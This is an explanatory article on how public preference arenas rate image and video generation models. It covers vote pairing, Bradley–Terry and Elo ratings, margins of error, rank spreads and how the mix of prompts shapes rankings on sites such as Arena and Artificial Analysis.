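The question of easy opponents came up in 2024 at one of the first public arenas for images and video. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes this University of Waterloo site, which covered generating images from text, editing images, and generating video from text. Between February and October 2024, it collected about 6,300 votes on image generation, 1,154 on editing and 2,024 on video, for 35 openly available models. Playground V2.5, MagicBrush and Stable Video Diffusion led the three rankings. The site used a Bradley–Terry fit, so the order of votes did not affect the ratings.

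GenAI Arena paired models at random, but some pairs still met much more often than others. Playground V2.5 met SDXL-Turbo 93 times but most other models about 50 times. Jiang and colleagues suspected that this kind of imbalance had helped the video model T2V-Turbo, which ranked third with 1085 points. They suggested that the model had met too many low-ranked opponents and too few high-ranked ones, and that easy and hard matches carried similar weight in the calculation.

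Easy matches alone do not explain T2V-Turbo's rating, because the Bradley–Terry fit already allows for weak opponents. They could have raised the rating only if T2V-Turbo beat weak models more often than the other models' ratings would predict. The fit may be poor, since T2V-Turbo, VideoCrafter2 and AnimateDiff formed an apparent cycle in the analysis by Gharat and colleagues. Chance could also explain the result. VideoCrafter2 and AnimateDiff both had 1068 points, only 17 fewer than T2V-Turbo, whose confidence interval extended more than 30 points in each direction.

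Another apparent anomaly is that Playground V2.5 won 58% of its matches against PixArt-σ, although its 103-point lead implies 64%. This is just as uncertain, because with about 50 votes, a difference of six percentage points is within the normal range of chance.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the votes were sensible. They divided 350 of them among themselves and discarded 47 because of unsafe content or technical faults. Of the remaining 303, they judged 231 (76.24%) to be clearly reasonable, 21 (6.93%) to be wrong, and 51 to be defensible, though a different choice would have been defensible too. This makes careless voting an unlikely explanation for most of the ranking, but the check was lenient because the reviewers ran the site and assessed existing votes instead of choosing between the outputs independently.

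### Uneven pairing on purpose

Operators often have good reasons to give some pairs more votes than others. A vote between evenly matched models provides nearly three times as much information about the gap between them as a vote between models where one wins 90% of the time. LMSYS therefore concentrated votes on models of similar strength, and later designed a rule that favours the pair that would gain the most precision from another vote.

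*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) reports simulations of people comparing texts. In every set-up, pairing texts with similar scores worked better than pairing them at random, and Bradley–Terry scores were more accurate than Elo scores. However, each simulated text had one true score, so the simulations didn't test what happens when a single scale fits badly.

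In that case, LMSYS corrects the ratings by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would be drawn. If one pair is four times as likely to be drawn as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much. In the example with X and Y, if three quarters of A's votes came from matches with Y, the weighting would change A's rating from 1522 to 1552, the rating that equal numbers of matches produce.

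Arena (2026) states in its policy that, thanks to this reweighting, its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the probabilities. This is true only in the sense that the weights recover the ratings the models would get if every pair on the list met equally often. But equal pairing is a convention. In the example, 1552 is no more correct than 1600 or 1491, and A's rating would fall again if the operator added several more weak models like Y. Reweighting also makes ratings less precise when it gives a lot of weight to a few votes on a rarely drawn pair.

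It is unclear how long Arena's published ratings have included the correction. LMSYS described the weights in its 2024 paper, but LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the company's later ranking software, lists reweighting among the upgrades of "the past few months".

Uneven pairing can also make confidence intervals too narrow. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tested four ways of choosing pairs, each of which drew a pair at random 10% of the time. With inverse weights, 90% confidence intervals contained the true gap close to 90% of the time. Without such a correction, the intervals missed it too often. The method needs the random draws because weights cannot make up for a pair that is never compared.

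### When winners meet winners

Design Arena chooses opponents partly by result. Each of its tournaments has four models and opens with two random matches. The two winners then play each other, as do the two losers. The models that finish second and third also play a deciding match, so each is compared in three votes per prompt, while the first and last are compared in two. Design Arena gives every vote equal weight.

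Pairing winners with each other would not distort the ratings if the Bradley–Terry model were true and each vote were an independent test of the two models. But all five votes on a prompt compare the same four outputs, so a model reaches the winners' match mainly on prompts where its output happens to be good.

Suppose an erratic model produces a brilliant image for one prompt in five and a poor one for the rest. A steady model always produces a good image, and two average models always produce a fair one. Voters always choose the better image. If they compared the erratic model with the steady one on each of 15 prompts, the erratic model would win 3 times and lose 12.

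In the tournament, the random draw pairs these two models in the first round on about 5 of the 15 prompts, and the erratic one wins 1 of those matches. On the other 10 prompts, they meet only if both win their first match. They do so on the 2 prompts where the erratic model is brilliant, and it wins both times. The erratic model's recorded result is 3 wins and 4 losses, a win rate of 43% instead of 20%.

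Inverse weighting can't fully correct this, because most of the matches the erratic model would probably lose are never voted on. Counting only the first two matches on each prompt would avoid the problem, since Design Arena draws those pairs at random, but it would discard three fifths of the votes. The example is extreme, and the distortion on the real site depends on how much each model's output quality varies from prompt to prompt.

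### Weak links between groups of models

Even when votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the choice of opponents can affect the ratings if too few votes connect one group of models to another. Suppose a leaderboard has thousands of votes among ten older models and thousands among ten newer ones, but only 20 votes between the groups, all comparing the same two models. If the newer of the two wins 12 of those votes, its fitted rating is 70 points higher, and if it wins 13, the lead is 108 points. That one vote moves all ten newer models by about 37 points relative to all ten older ones, while the gaps within each group stay the same. With no votes between the groups, the results would not show which group is better.

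Retiring models can weaken these links, because new models can no longer be compared directly with the retired ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that, of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena up to April 2025, the site had stopped using 205 without notice, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. Nearly two thirds of those 205 models were open-weight or open-source, so the weaker links may affect such models most. Arena now promises in its policy to publish a list of all retired models.

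The same study found that some models appeared far more often than others. On some days a model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of matches, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, but they proposed LMSYS's own rule as the remedy, which directs votes to the pairs with the most uncertain results.

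## What does a gap in points mean, and which scores can be compared?

The Elo formula converts the gap between two ratings into the expected result of a vote between the two models.

| Gap in points | Expected score of the higher-rated model | Its wins minus its losses in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 3 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 7 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 14 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 28 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 52 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 82 |

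If two models are evenly matched, a gain of seven points raises a model's expected score by about one percentage point. Further points add less, and widening the gap from 200 to 400 points raises the expected score by only 15 percentage points.

Gaps near the top of a leaderboard are often modest. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was 92 points ahead of the tenth-ranked model, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5. That gap implies an expected score of 63% for Sunburst, so voters would prefer the tenth model's image more than a third of the time.

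The same expected score can come from different patterns of votes. A score of 64% could mean that every voter leans slightly towards the better model, that 64% of voters always choose it, or that it wins on 64% of prompts and loses on the rest. Where ties count as half a win, 57% could mean 37 wins, 40 ties and 23 losses out of 100 votes. For two versions of the same model, the true figure may be further from 50% than the table suggests, as Bakshi and colleagues found for chatbots.

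### Why percentages of a rating mean nothing

In November 2026, Arena (2026) reported that the best open model for commercial design, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had "87% of the frontier score". The leader had 1,420 points, so the open model had about 1,235. But the scale's zero point is a convention, and moving it would change the percentage without changing any prediction.

| Points added to every rating | Leader | Best open model | Percentage of the leader's rating | Open model's expected score |
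|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,420 | 1,235 | 87% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 2,420 | 2,235 | 92% | 26% |
| −1,000 | 420 | 235 | 56% | 26% |

Percentages of a Celsius temperature have the same problem. Ratios of strengths in the Bradley–Terry model do make sense, because they give the odds of winning. A gap of 185 points means the open model wins about 34 votes for every 100 that the leader wins, so its strength is about 34% of the leader's.

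A rating also measures a model only relative to its rivals. *Image Generators in the Arena* reported that Midjourney v6 beat more than a dozen other models when Artificial Analysis opened its leaderboard in 2024. In September 2026 it ranked 115th, with 874 points. It fell because many stronger models had arrived, not because its images had become worse.

A high rating also doesn't mean that a model's outputs are usable, because voters can prefer one of two unusable pictures. GPT Image 2 took first place on Arena, but a few weeks later, in May 2026, Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) reported that the model reliably failed on crowd scenes.

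### What an anchor does

Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, at 1000. The September leaderboard therefore lists that model's margin of error as zero, although its results come from 19,992 samples and are as subject to chance as any other model's. If FLUX.2 [dev] did worse than it should have by chance, every other model's rating would be too high. The margin of error listed for any other model applies to the gap between its rating and that of FLUX.2 [dev].

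An operator can also anchor the average. Suppose 50 models average 1000 points and five new ones are added with scores of 1300. The average rises to about 1027, so the operator subtracts about 27 points from every model's score to bring the average back to 1000. The gaps between models stay the same.

A new anchor or a drifting average moves all ratings by the same amount. If some models' ratings move much further than others, something else must also have changed.

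### GPT Image 2 on Artificial Analysis

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had 1339 points on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in June 2026 and 1171 in September, under the same label and at the same "high" quality setting. The scores of five other models that appeared in both months also fell.

| Model | Developer | June 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (high) | OpenAI | 1339 | 1171 | −168 |
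| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | OpenAI | 1265 | 1105 | −160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | HiDream | 1265 | 1020 | −245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1255 | 1124 | −131 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | NVIDIA | 1230 | 993 | −237 |
| ERNIE Image | Baidu | 1167 | 913 | −254 |

A new zero point can't account for all of this, because it would shift every score equally and the falls range from 131 to 254 points. HiDream's model tied with GPT Image 1.5 in June but was 85 points behind in September, which lowers its expected score against that model from 50% to 38%. Nano Banana 2 went from 10 points behind GPT Image 1.5 to 19 points ahead. HiDream's model was new in June, so its rating may have rested on few votes then. But the differences are generally much larger than the September margins of about 8 or 9 points.

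Artificial Analysis changed several things that could have contributed. In June it attributed the ratings to "blind user votes", but it now relies on private evaluators, who see short hints about what each prompt is meant to test. The current rating includes only votes on prompts from version 2 of the benchmark and weights each use case equally. For version 2.1, the company also removed some models and revised its calculation.

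The published information doesn't show how much of GPT Image 2's 168-point fall came from a new zero point and how much came from new voters, prompts or rivals. Artificial Analysis lists the changes between versions 2.0 and 2.1, but not the changes it made when it adopted version 2, and its methodology page doesn't give the anchor for the June ratings.

### GPT Image 2 on Arena

When GPT Image 2 appeared on Arena in April 2026, Arena (2026) announced a score of 1,512. That put it 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 with web search, the largest lead Arena had seen. The gap implied that GPT Image 2 would win about 80% of votes between the two. On 29 April, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) repeated the figure and credited the lead to the model's ability to plan an image before drawing it.

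On 5 May, Arena updated the score to reflect "performance across Arena's full user base". This implies that the launch score came from only some users, but the changelog doesn't identify them or give the size of the correction.

In April, GPT Image 2 had 1,512 points in Arena's ranking for all prompts. By 21 November, it had 1,386 in the ranking for commercial design. The scores cover different prompts, so the 126-point difference doesn't show that its rating fell. Nano Banana 2 with web search had almost the same rating on both lists, 1,270 for all prompts and 1,266 for commercial design. GPT Image 2 therefore led it by 242 points on the first list and 120 on the second. A different zero point wouldn't change the lead, so it can't be the only reason the scores differ.

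The May correction and the change of category are two likely causes. The votes also changed on 26 October, when Arena began counting image comparisons from sessions in which users work with AI agents. Newer models may also have contributed, because new opponents can change the gap between two older models when a single scale fits the votes poorly. Four newer OpenAI image models were within 34 points of GPT Image 2 in November. Arena doesn't publish a breakdown of these effects.

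A score can also change because the operator gets the images from a different service. Arena had been running two NVIDIA Cosmos3 models through the hosting company fal.ai. In August 2026, it replaced their scores with scores from the models' native service.

### Why points differ between platforms

BudgetPixel, which sells image generation, runs its own arena. In October 2026, BudgetPixel's *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026) gave the model 1577 points from 3,879 votes. That is 406 points more than it had on Artificial Analysis in September, yet it ranked third on both leaderboards and in Arena's November ranking for commercial design. The agreement is partly luck, because BudgetPixel ranked 25 models, Artificial Analysis 165 and Arena 87, and because Arena tested the model at the "medium" quality setting and Artificial Analysis at "high".

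Gaps between two models don't reliably carry over from one leaderboard to another either. The 79-point gain that Microsoft AI advertised for MAI-Image-2.6 over MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena implies that voters would prefer the newer model 61% of the time. On Artificial Analysis in September, the gap was 45 points, which implies 56%. The margins of error on the two Artificial Analysis ratings were 10 and 8 points, so sampling error in those ratings is unlikely to explain the difference between the gaps.

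Careless voting can shrink gaps. Suppose attentive voters prefer A to B 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 200 points. If a quarter of all votes are coin flips, A wins about 69.5% of the votes, and the gap shrinks to 143 points. Two platforms with the same models and prompts could therefore report different gaps because one has more attentive voters.

The choice of prompts can widen gaps in a similar way. Each month, Artificial Analysis flags prompts for retirement if the higher-rated model does no better on them than chance. Suppose A wins 70% of votes on four fifths of the prompts and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 66%, which puts it 115 points ahead. If the operator replaces the prompts in the last fifth with ones like the others, A's win rate rises to 70% and its lead to 147 points, although neither model has changed.

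### How many votes does a gap need?

Even with fixed models, prompts and voters, chance affects the result. If A wins a share p of its votes against B, the gap in points is

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

With n independent votes, the observed share typically differs by chance from the true share p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. Near an even split, this is about 0.5/√n.

To convert that error into points, multiply it by the slope of the formula for d, which is 400 / (ln 10 × p(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, the slope is about 695, so an error of one percentage point in the win rate shifts the gap by about seven points. The standard error of the gap is therefore

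695 × 0.5/√n, or about 347/√n points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 681/√n points.

| Votes between the two models | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 points |
| 1,000 | ±22 points |
| about 4,600 | ±10 points |
| about 18,500 | ±5 points |
| about 464,000 | ±1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. Uneven matches also need more votes than even ones. If A wins 80% of the time, the standard error is about 434/√n points for n votes, so the same precision takes about 56% more votes than in an even match.

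On a leaderboard, a model faces many opponents. If they were all evenly matched with it and their ratings were known exactly, the margin on its rating would again be 681/√n, where n now counts the votes from all its matches. Real margins should be wider, because the opponents' ratings are uncertain and some matches are lopsided.

OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) lists image ratings copied from Arena in February. GPT Image 1.5 had a published margin of ±5 points from 41,719 votes, while the formula gives ±3.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image had about twice as many votes but the same published margin. Part of the extra width probably comes from the weights Arena uses to correct for uneven pairing, since Arena reported wider intervals when it introduced an improved version of them in July 2025.

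Some margins on Artificial Analysis are narrower than the formula allows. For example, it gave Microsoft's MAI-Image-2-Efficient a margin of ±10 points from 1,982 samples, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to that many independent votes gives about ±15 at best. The methodology page doesn't explain the difference. The calculation may use information beyond the listed samples, or it may pull uncertain ratings towards a common value.

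### Reading a confidence interval

If an operator repeated the whole vote many times under the same conditions, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the rating that unlimited votes would produce. Arena used to estimate its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing votes and recalculating the ratings each time. In July 2025, Arena replaced this with a direct formula that gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

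The interval matters most for new models, which have few votes. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reports that on Arena's image editing leaderboard in early 2026, GPT Image 1.5 was first with 1,407 points from about 50,000 votes, and Nano Banana 2 with web search was second with 1,401 from about 3,000. The formula gives margins of at least 3 points for GPT Image 1.5 and 12 for Nano Banana 2. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 13 points. The six-point gap is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better.

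The order of two models can be clear even when their intervals overlap. Suppose they are 15 points apart and each score has an independent margin of 9 points. The intervals overlap, but the margin on the gap is about 12.7 points, so the gap is distinguishable from zero.

### Rank spread

A confidence interval applies to one model's rating, but readers usually care about its rank, which also depends on the other models' ratings. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed its lower limit.

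The top three models in the February copy illustrate the rule.

| Model | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1248 | 1243–1253 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image 2K | 1237 | 1232–1242 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 1233 | 1228–1238 | 2–3 |

GPT Image 1.5 is alone in first place because the lower limit of its interval is one point above the next model's upper limit. The two Gemini entries share second and third place because their intervals overlap.

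Arena's rule is cautious because it calculates a model's worst rank as if the model had the lowest rating in its interval and every rival had the highest in its own, which is unlikely. Artificial Analysis instead simulates the whole leaderboard to find a range of ranks. Its range for GPT Image 2 (high) is third place only, while Arena's rule, applied to the same rounded intervals, would give second to fourth.

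Neither method covers every source of error. On a leaderboard of 165 models, even perfectly calculated 95% intervals would miss the true rating for about eight models, and a reader can't tell which ones. The intervals also take the prompts, voters and statistical model as given, so they don't show how much a rating would change with other prompts or how poorly a single scale fits the votes.

Correlated votes also make the intervals too narrow. Suppose each evaluator casts 20 votes on the same pair of models and any two of those votes have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times what it would be with independent votes. The true margin of error is about 40% wider, and 13,645 votes provide only as much information as about 7,000 independent ones.

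Scores can also change after a release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it collects enough votes after the public launch. The published margin of error covers only sampling error in the votes so far, so it doesn't account for changes in who votes or what they ask for.

### Which comparisons are sound?

Comparisons between categories need care because each category has its own zero point. In its image-editing benchmark, Artificial Analysis sets FLUX.2 [dev] to 1000 in every category. If another model has 1100 points in one category and 1050 in another, its lead over FLUX.2 [dev] is larger in the first. That may only mean that FLUX.2 [dev] is worse at the first kind of work. The gap between the same two models in each category is more informative. Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Image-2.6 gained 91 points over its predecessor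 in text rendering and 79 overall, which correspond to expected scores of 63% and 61%.

| Comparison | What is sound | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on the same leaderboard, category and date | The gap, converted into an expected score and read with its margin | The ratio of the ratings, or a claim that either model is good enough to use |
| Two categories on one leaderboard | The gap between the same two models in each category | One model's rating in one category against its rating in the other |
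| Two dates on one leaderboard | The gap between the same two unchanged models, if the prompts, voters and method also stayed the same | A rise or fall in one model's rating as a measure of whether it improved |
| Two platforms | Whether both put the same model ahead by more than the margin of error | The ratings themselves, or the exact size of a gap |

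## How does the mix of prompts decide the overall ranking?

The gap between two models depends on what people asked for, even on the same leaderboard and date. An overall rating is roughly an average over all the prompts behind it. If one model is better at art and another at functional design, which one ranks higher depends on the prompt mix, the share of votes that come from each kind of prompt.

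### Two models and two scenarios

Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes on art but only 40% of votes on functional design. The art votes alone would put A 147 points ahead, and the design votes alone would put it 70 points behind. If s is the share of art among all the votes, A's pooled win rate is

0.7s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.3s

A leads if this is more than 0.5, so art must supply more than one third of the votes.

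| Share of art | A's pooled win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −70 |
| 20% | 46% | −28 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | +35 |
| 100% | 70% | +147 |

The models and the voters' tastes are the same in every row. A site where people mostly want posters and logos would rank B first, and a site with an even split would rank A first. More votes would reduce the uncertainty in each site's ranking, but the two rankings would still differ.

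The mix can reverse the order of two models only if each wins most votes in at least one scenario. Otherwise, it changes only the size of the lead. Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Image-2.6 improved on its predecessor in every category measured on Arena, so the improvement doesn't depend on how common each category is. But the size of the advertised 79-point gain does depend on the mix. If everyone on the site had wanted text in their images, the gain would have been closer to the 91 points for text rendering. With three or more models, mixing scenarios can also produce a cycle, as it did for A, B and C earlier.

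### Averaging win rates or averaging ratings

An operator could instead rate the models separately in each scenario and average the ratings. In the example with an even split, +147 and −70 average to about +38, close to the 35 points from the pooled votes.

Pooling the votes can produce a different winner from averaging the rating gaps when one scenario is lopsided. Suppose model A wins 95% of votes against model B on art, which puts it 512 points ahead, and 30% on design, which puts it 147 points behind. If art supplies a quarter of the votes and design the rest, A's pooled win rate is about 46%, which puts it 26 points behind overall. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by their share of the votes, instead puts A about 17.5 points ahead.

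Raising a win rate from 85% to 95% adds 210 Elo points, but raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 70. Averaging ratings therefore favors a model that dominates one scenario, while averaging win rates counts each extra vote equally. The pooled win rate is also simpler to interpret, because it is the chance that a voter prefers model A on a prompt drawn at random from the mix.

When there are only two models, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled votes averages their win rates across use cases. Artificial Analysis says its overall rating gives equal weight to every use case and capability, which could mean averaging either win rates or ratings.

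### What people ask for on Arena

In February 2026, Arena published an analysis of more than 4 million prompts for images. Arena clustered the prompts, grouping similar ones together, and defined seven categories.

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery | Realistic photography and the look of film and television |
| Product, Branding & Commercial Design | Logos, advertisements, packaging, merchandise, business websites and apps |
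| Cartoon, Anime & Fantasy | Manga, comics, mythology and other stylised or imaginary subjects |
| Art | Art movements, traditional techniques and non-commercial expression |
| Portraits | People or characters whose face, pose or identity is central |
| Text Rendering | Images that must contain readable, accurate text |
| 3D Imaging & Modeling | Sculpted characters, figurines, low-poly scenes and 3D icons |

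Photorealistic and cinematic prompts made up about 43% of the total and 3D prompts about 10%. The larger a category's share, the more an improvement in it raises a model's overall rating. If a model evenly matched with its rivals raises its win rate on photorealistic and cinematic prompts by ten percentage points, its overall win rate rises by 4.3 points, which adds about 30 points to its rating. The same improvement on 3D prompts adds about 7 points.

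The seven categories' shares don't add up to 100%, because a prompt can have several labels or none. A vote on a poster with a slogan can count in both the commercial design and the text rendering categories, but it counts only once in the overall ranking. So nobody can reconstruct the overall rating from the category ratings and vote counts alone.

Votes that count in two categories also make those categories look more alike. Suppose the art and design categories share half of their votes, and A wins 55% of the shared votes, 70% of the other art votes and 40% of the other design votes. A's win rate is then 62.5% in art and 47.5% in design, a difference of 15 percentage points. Without the shared votes, the difference would be 30 points.

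Arena's vote counts give a rough idea of the mix of art and commercial design prompts. Arena had 953,510 votes on art on 29 November 2026 and 2,202,267 on commercial design on 21 November, so art supplied about 30% of the combined total. With that mix, B would lead A by about 7 points in the first example. If there were about 15% more art votes, A and B would be level.

### Where the labels miss

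Arena's "Art" category is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. It covers styles such as Impressionism and stained glass, but anime illustrations and fantasy landscapes belong to a separate category. That category is large, with 2,117,477 votes when Arena (2026) updated it on 25 May.

Commercial design is broader than functional design. Arena's example is an indie musician's album cover. The prompt describes a photorealistic, cinematic image of a spring meadow meeting a winter landscape, with no text or logos. Although an album cover serves a practical purpose, voters comparing these images will mostly judge faces, light and mood, so a model could win many of these votes and still be bad at lettering or layout.

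Film stills and landscape photographs count in the same ranking, because photorealistic and cinematic imagery share a category. The example for that category is a misty Danish village in the style of a photograph from a Nikon camera. A model's rank there is little help in judging whether it can produce storyboards or keep a character looking the same in every shot, either of which someone planning a film may need.

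Artificial Analysis groups prompts differently from Arena, with separate use cases for live-action film, animation and gaming, marketing, and user interfaces, among others. Film includes storyboards and character sheets as well as stills. Book covers come under "Consumer", posters under marketing, and packaging under retail, so no single use case corresponds to Arena's commercial design category. The site also generates every image as a square, which suits an album cover better than a widescreen film frame or a phone screen.

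### The mix changes over time

Newer models on Arena have faced a different mix of prompts from older ones. By 9 April 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 2,086,258 votes on photorealistic and cinematic prompts and 1,153,893 on text rendering, or 55 text votes for every 100 photorealistic ones across all models. MAI-Image-2, which had joined the leaderboard three weeks earlier, had 78 text votes for every 100 photorealistic ones, and Reve v1.5, which joined in February, had 82. Portraits showed a smaller difference in the other direction. MAI-Image-2 had 50 portrait votes for every 100 photorealistic ones, compared with 57 across all models.

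The most likely explanation is that requests for text had become more common. If so, an older model's rating would still partly reflect what people wanted in 2025, while a new model's rating would depend more on how well it renders text.

A popular release can also change the mix of prompts. In September 2025, Arena reported that Google's Nano Banana had brought in so many people who wanted images that some were asking for them from models that could read images but not create them. Arena removed those prompts from the ranking.

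New sources of votes can have the same effect. In May 2026, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and noted that these chats had longer and harder prompts and more coding. The site also added votes from AI-agent sessions in October, which visitors can view as a separate ranking.

### What Arena's filter does to the ratings

The filter that removes about 15% of image prompts as noise also changes the mix. Arena uses a language model to find prompts that don't clearly ask for an image or that belong elsewhere on the site. Besides the résumé and the random text, these prompts include instructions for video and requests to edit a picture that the user forgot to upload. In January 2026, shortly before Arena added the filter, it had 4,269,684 image votes. If votes were spread evenly over the prompts, the filter would have removed about 640,000 of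 them.

Removing the unusable prompts spread the ratings further apart. Strong models gained points and weak ones lost them, as one would expect if votes on those prompts are nearly random.

Arena describes the filtered rankings as more stable and reliable. That is plausible, but wider gaps between scores don't prove it on their own. Removing any prompts on which the models are evenly matched would widen the gaps, even if those prompts were sensible. It is also debatable whether some of the rejected prompts are noise. One describes a slow zoom towards a woman asleep at a party, followed by a pan across the room. A still image can't show the camera moving, but a director working on a storyboard might well want a frame from that shot.

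### Should users or operators write the prompts?

Arena once had separate categories for prompts written by users and prompts supplied by the site, but it dropped them when it introduced the seven new categories. Its argument for the ranking now relies on user-written prompts, which show directly what people want from a model. The voter also knows what the prompt was meant to say. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites the model's ninth place on Arena and describes the ranking as "grounded in real-world user preferences".

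User-written prompts also vary widely. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page about a collection of votes on chatbots, notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. A model may therefore be compared with one rival on easy prompts and with another on hard ones. These differences even out over many votes, but they add noise to a new model's score.

An operator that supplies the prompts can test every model on the same ones and make sure that rare uses get enough votes. User interfaces might be a tiny share of what the public asks for, but they are one of ten equally weighted use cases on Artificial Analysis, which also covers nine capabilities such as layout, lighting and human anatomy. Artificial Analysis requires its prompts to be in plain English, with wording that doesn't favour any family of models.

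Collecting more votes on a fixed set of prompts can't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts, which is itself a sample. Suppose A and B are evenly matched on average, but A's chance of winning varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 700 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives the rating gap a 95% margin of error of about ±15 Elo points. With 5,000 prompts, the margin is about ±6. When Artificial Analysis opened its leaderboard in 2024, it generated just over 700 images per model.

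Developers can also tune a model to a fixed set of prompts if they learn what is in it. Artificial Analysis now replaces some of its prompts every month, partly for this reason, and compares them with recent prompts from real users to keep them realistic.

Rankings can also differ between sites that write their own prompts. *Z-Image* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Z-Image-Turbo ranked eighth on Artificial Analysis and fourth on Alibaba's AI Arena. Both sites ranked it first among open models. The prompts may partly explain the difference, but the sites also had different voters and rival models.

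### Why no mix is neutral

When a site's visitors write the prompts, the kinds of images they request most get the most weight in the overall ranking. That mix is sensible for predicting what those visitors will prefer, but a packaging designer has no reason to want a test in which 43% of the images are photorealistic or cinematic.

The mix that Artificial Analysis describes as providing "unbiased, even coverage" is even only across the list of use cases that the company drew up. Architecture and real estate count as much as marketing and advertising, although far more people may need the latter. If the company split marketing into posters and campaign visuals and kept the weights equal, marketing's share would rise from 10% to 18% without any change in what people use the models for.

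GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst came first on Artificial Analysis in September and in Arena's commercial design category in November, so its lead probably doesn't depend much on either mix of prompts. When models are closely matched, though, a single decision about prompts can determine their order.

When Alibaba tested Qwen-Image in 2025 on about 5,000 prompts that varied in subject, style, camera angle and other respects, it left out prompts that involved Chinese text because most of the commercial rivals couldn't produce it reliably, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*. The company did this to be fair to them, but it probably lowered Qwen-Image's rating. On OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark, Qwen-Image scored 0.963 for Chinese text and GPT Image 1 scored 0.650. Their scores for English text were closer, at 0.891 and 0.857.

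Qwen-Image finished 30 points behind the leader, Google's Imagen 4 Ultra, which implies it would win about 46% of votes between the two. If a tenth of the prompts had asked for Chinese text, and Qwen-Image had won 90% of the votes on those, the two models would have been level. Leaving those prompts out made sense for comparing the models on tasks they could all do, but a ranking for a designer making posters in Chinese would need to include them.

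## How far do public votes rank models differently for art, film and design?

On Arena, the rankings for art and commercial design are nearly the same. The same OpenAI model led both in November 2026, and the 44 models with comparable ranks kept the same order in 904 of 946 pairs. The remaining differences are mostly between closely matched models, and they grow when one of the categories calls for readable text. In video, whether a model produces sound can matter more than the kind of prompt.

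### Arena's first category rankings

Arena introduced seven image categories in early 2026 and illustrated them with seven models' ratings from 28 January. GPT Image 1.5 generally ranked first overall, but Google's Nano Banana Pro did better in 3D imaging. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits. FLUX.2 [dev] excelled in commercial design, art and text rendering but did worse than its peers in portraits.

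Arena picked these models as illustrations, so they don't show how common such differences are. Ranks can also exaggerate the differences. In April, the models in places 11 to 20 of the portrait ranking were within 19 points of each other, so a small gain in score could move a model up several places.

Arena's category rankings of 9 April include margins of error, so readers can check the contrast between Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 [dev]. Readers can identify the two models by their developers, licences and vote counts.

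| Category | Qwen-Image-2512 | FLUX.2 [dev] | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1145 ± 6 | 1145 ± 6 | None |
| Portraits | 1154 ± 7 | 1135 ± 7 | Qwen ahead by 19 |
| Text rendering | 1129 ± 6 | 1161 ± 7 | FLUX ahead by 32 |

The margin of error on each gap is about 9 or 10 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the reversal is small. The ratings imply that voters would prefer Qwen's image for 53% of portraits and FLUX's for 55% of images with text.

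### Art against commercial design

Arena's November rankings for art (29 November) and commercial design (21 November) cover newer models. Both are based on far fewer votes than the 5,367,560 that Arena (2026) had already counted in its overall ranking by 3 June.

| Model | Art | Commercial design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1st (1,422) | 1st (1,420) |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 2nd (1,418) | 2nd (1,397) |
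| GPT Image 2 | 5th (1,375) | 3rd (1,386) |
| Reve 2.1 | 10th (1,295) | 10th (1,316) |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 12th (1,276) | 14th (1,259) |
| Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 | 13th (1,274) | 9th (1,318) |
| Seedream 4.0 (2K) | 35th | 46th |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 51st | 39th |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 66th | 54th |
| FLUX1.1 [pro] | 74th | 82nd |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 76th | 66th |

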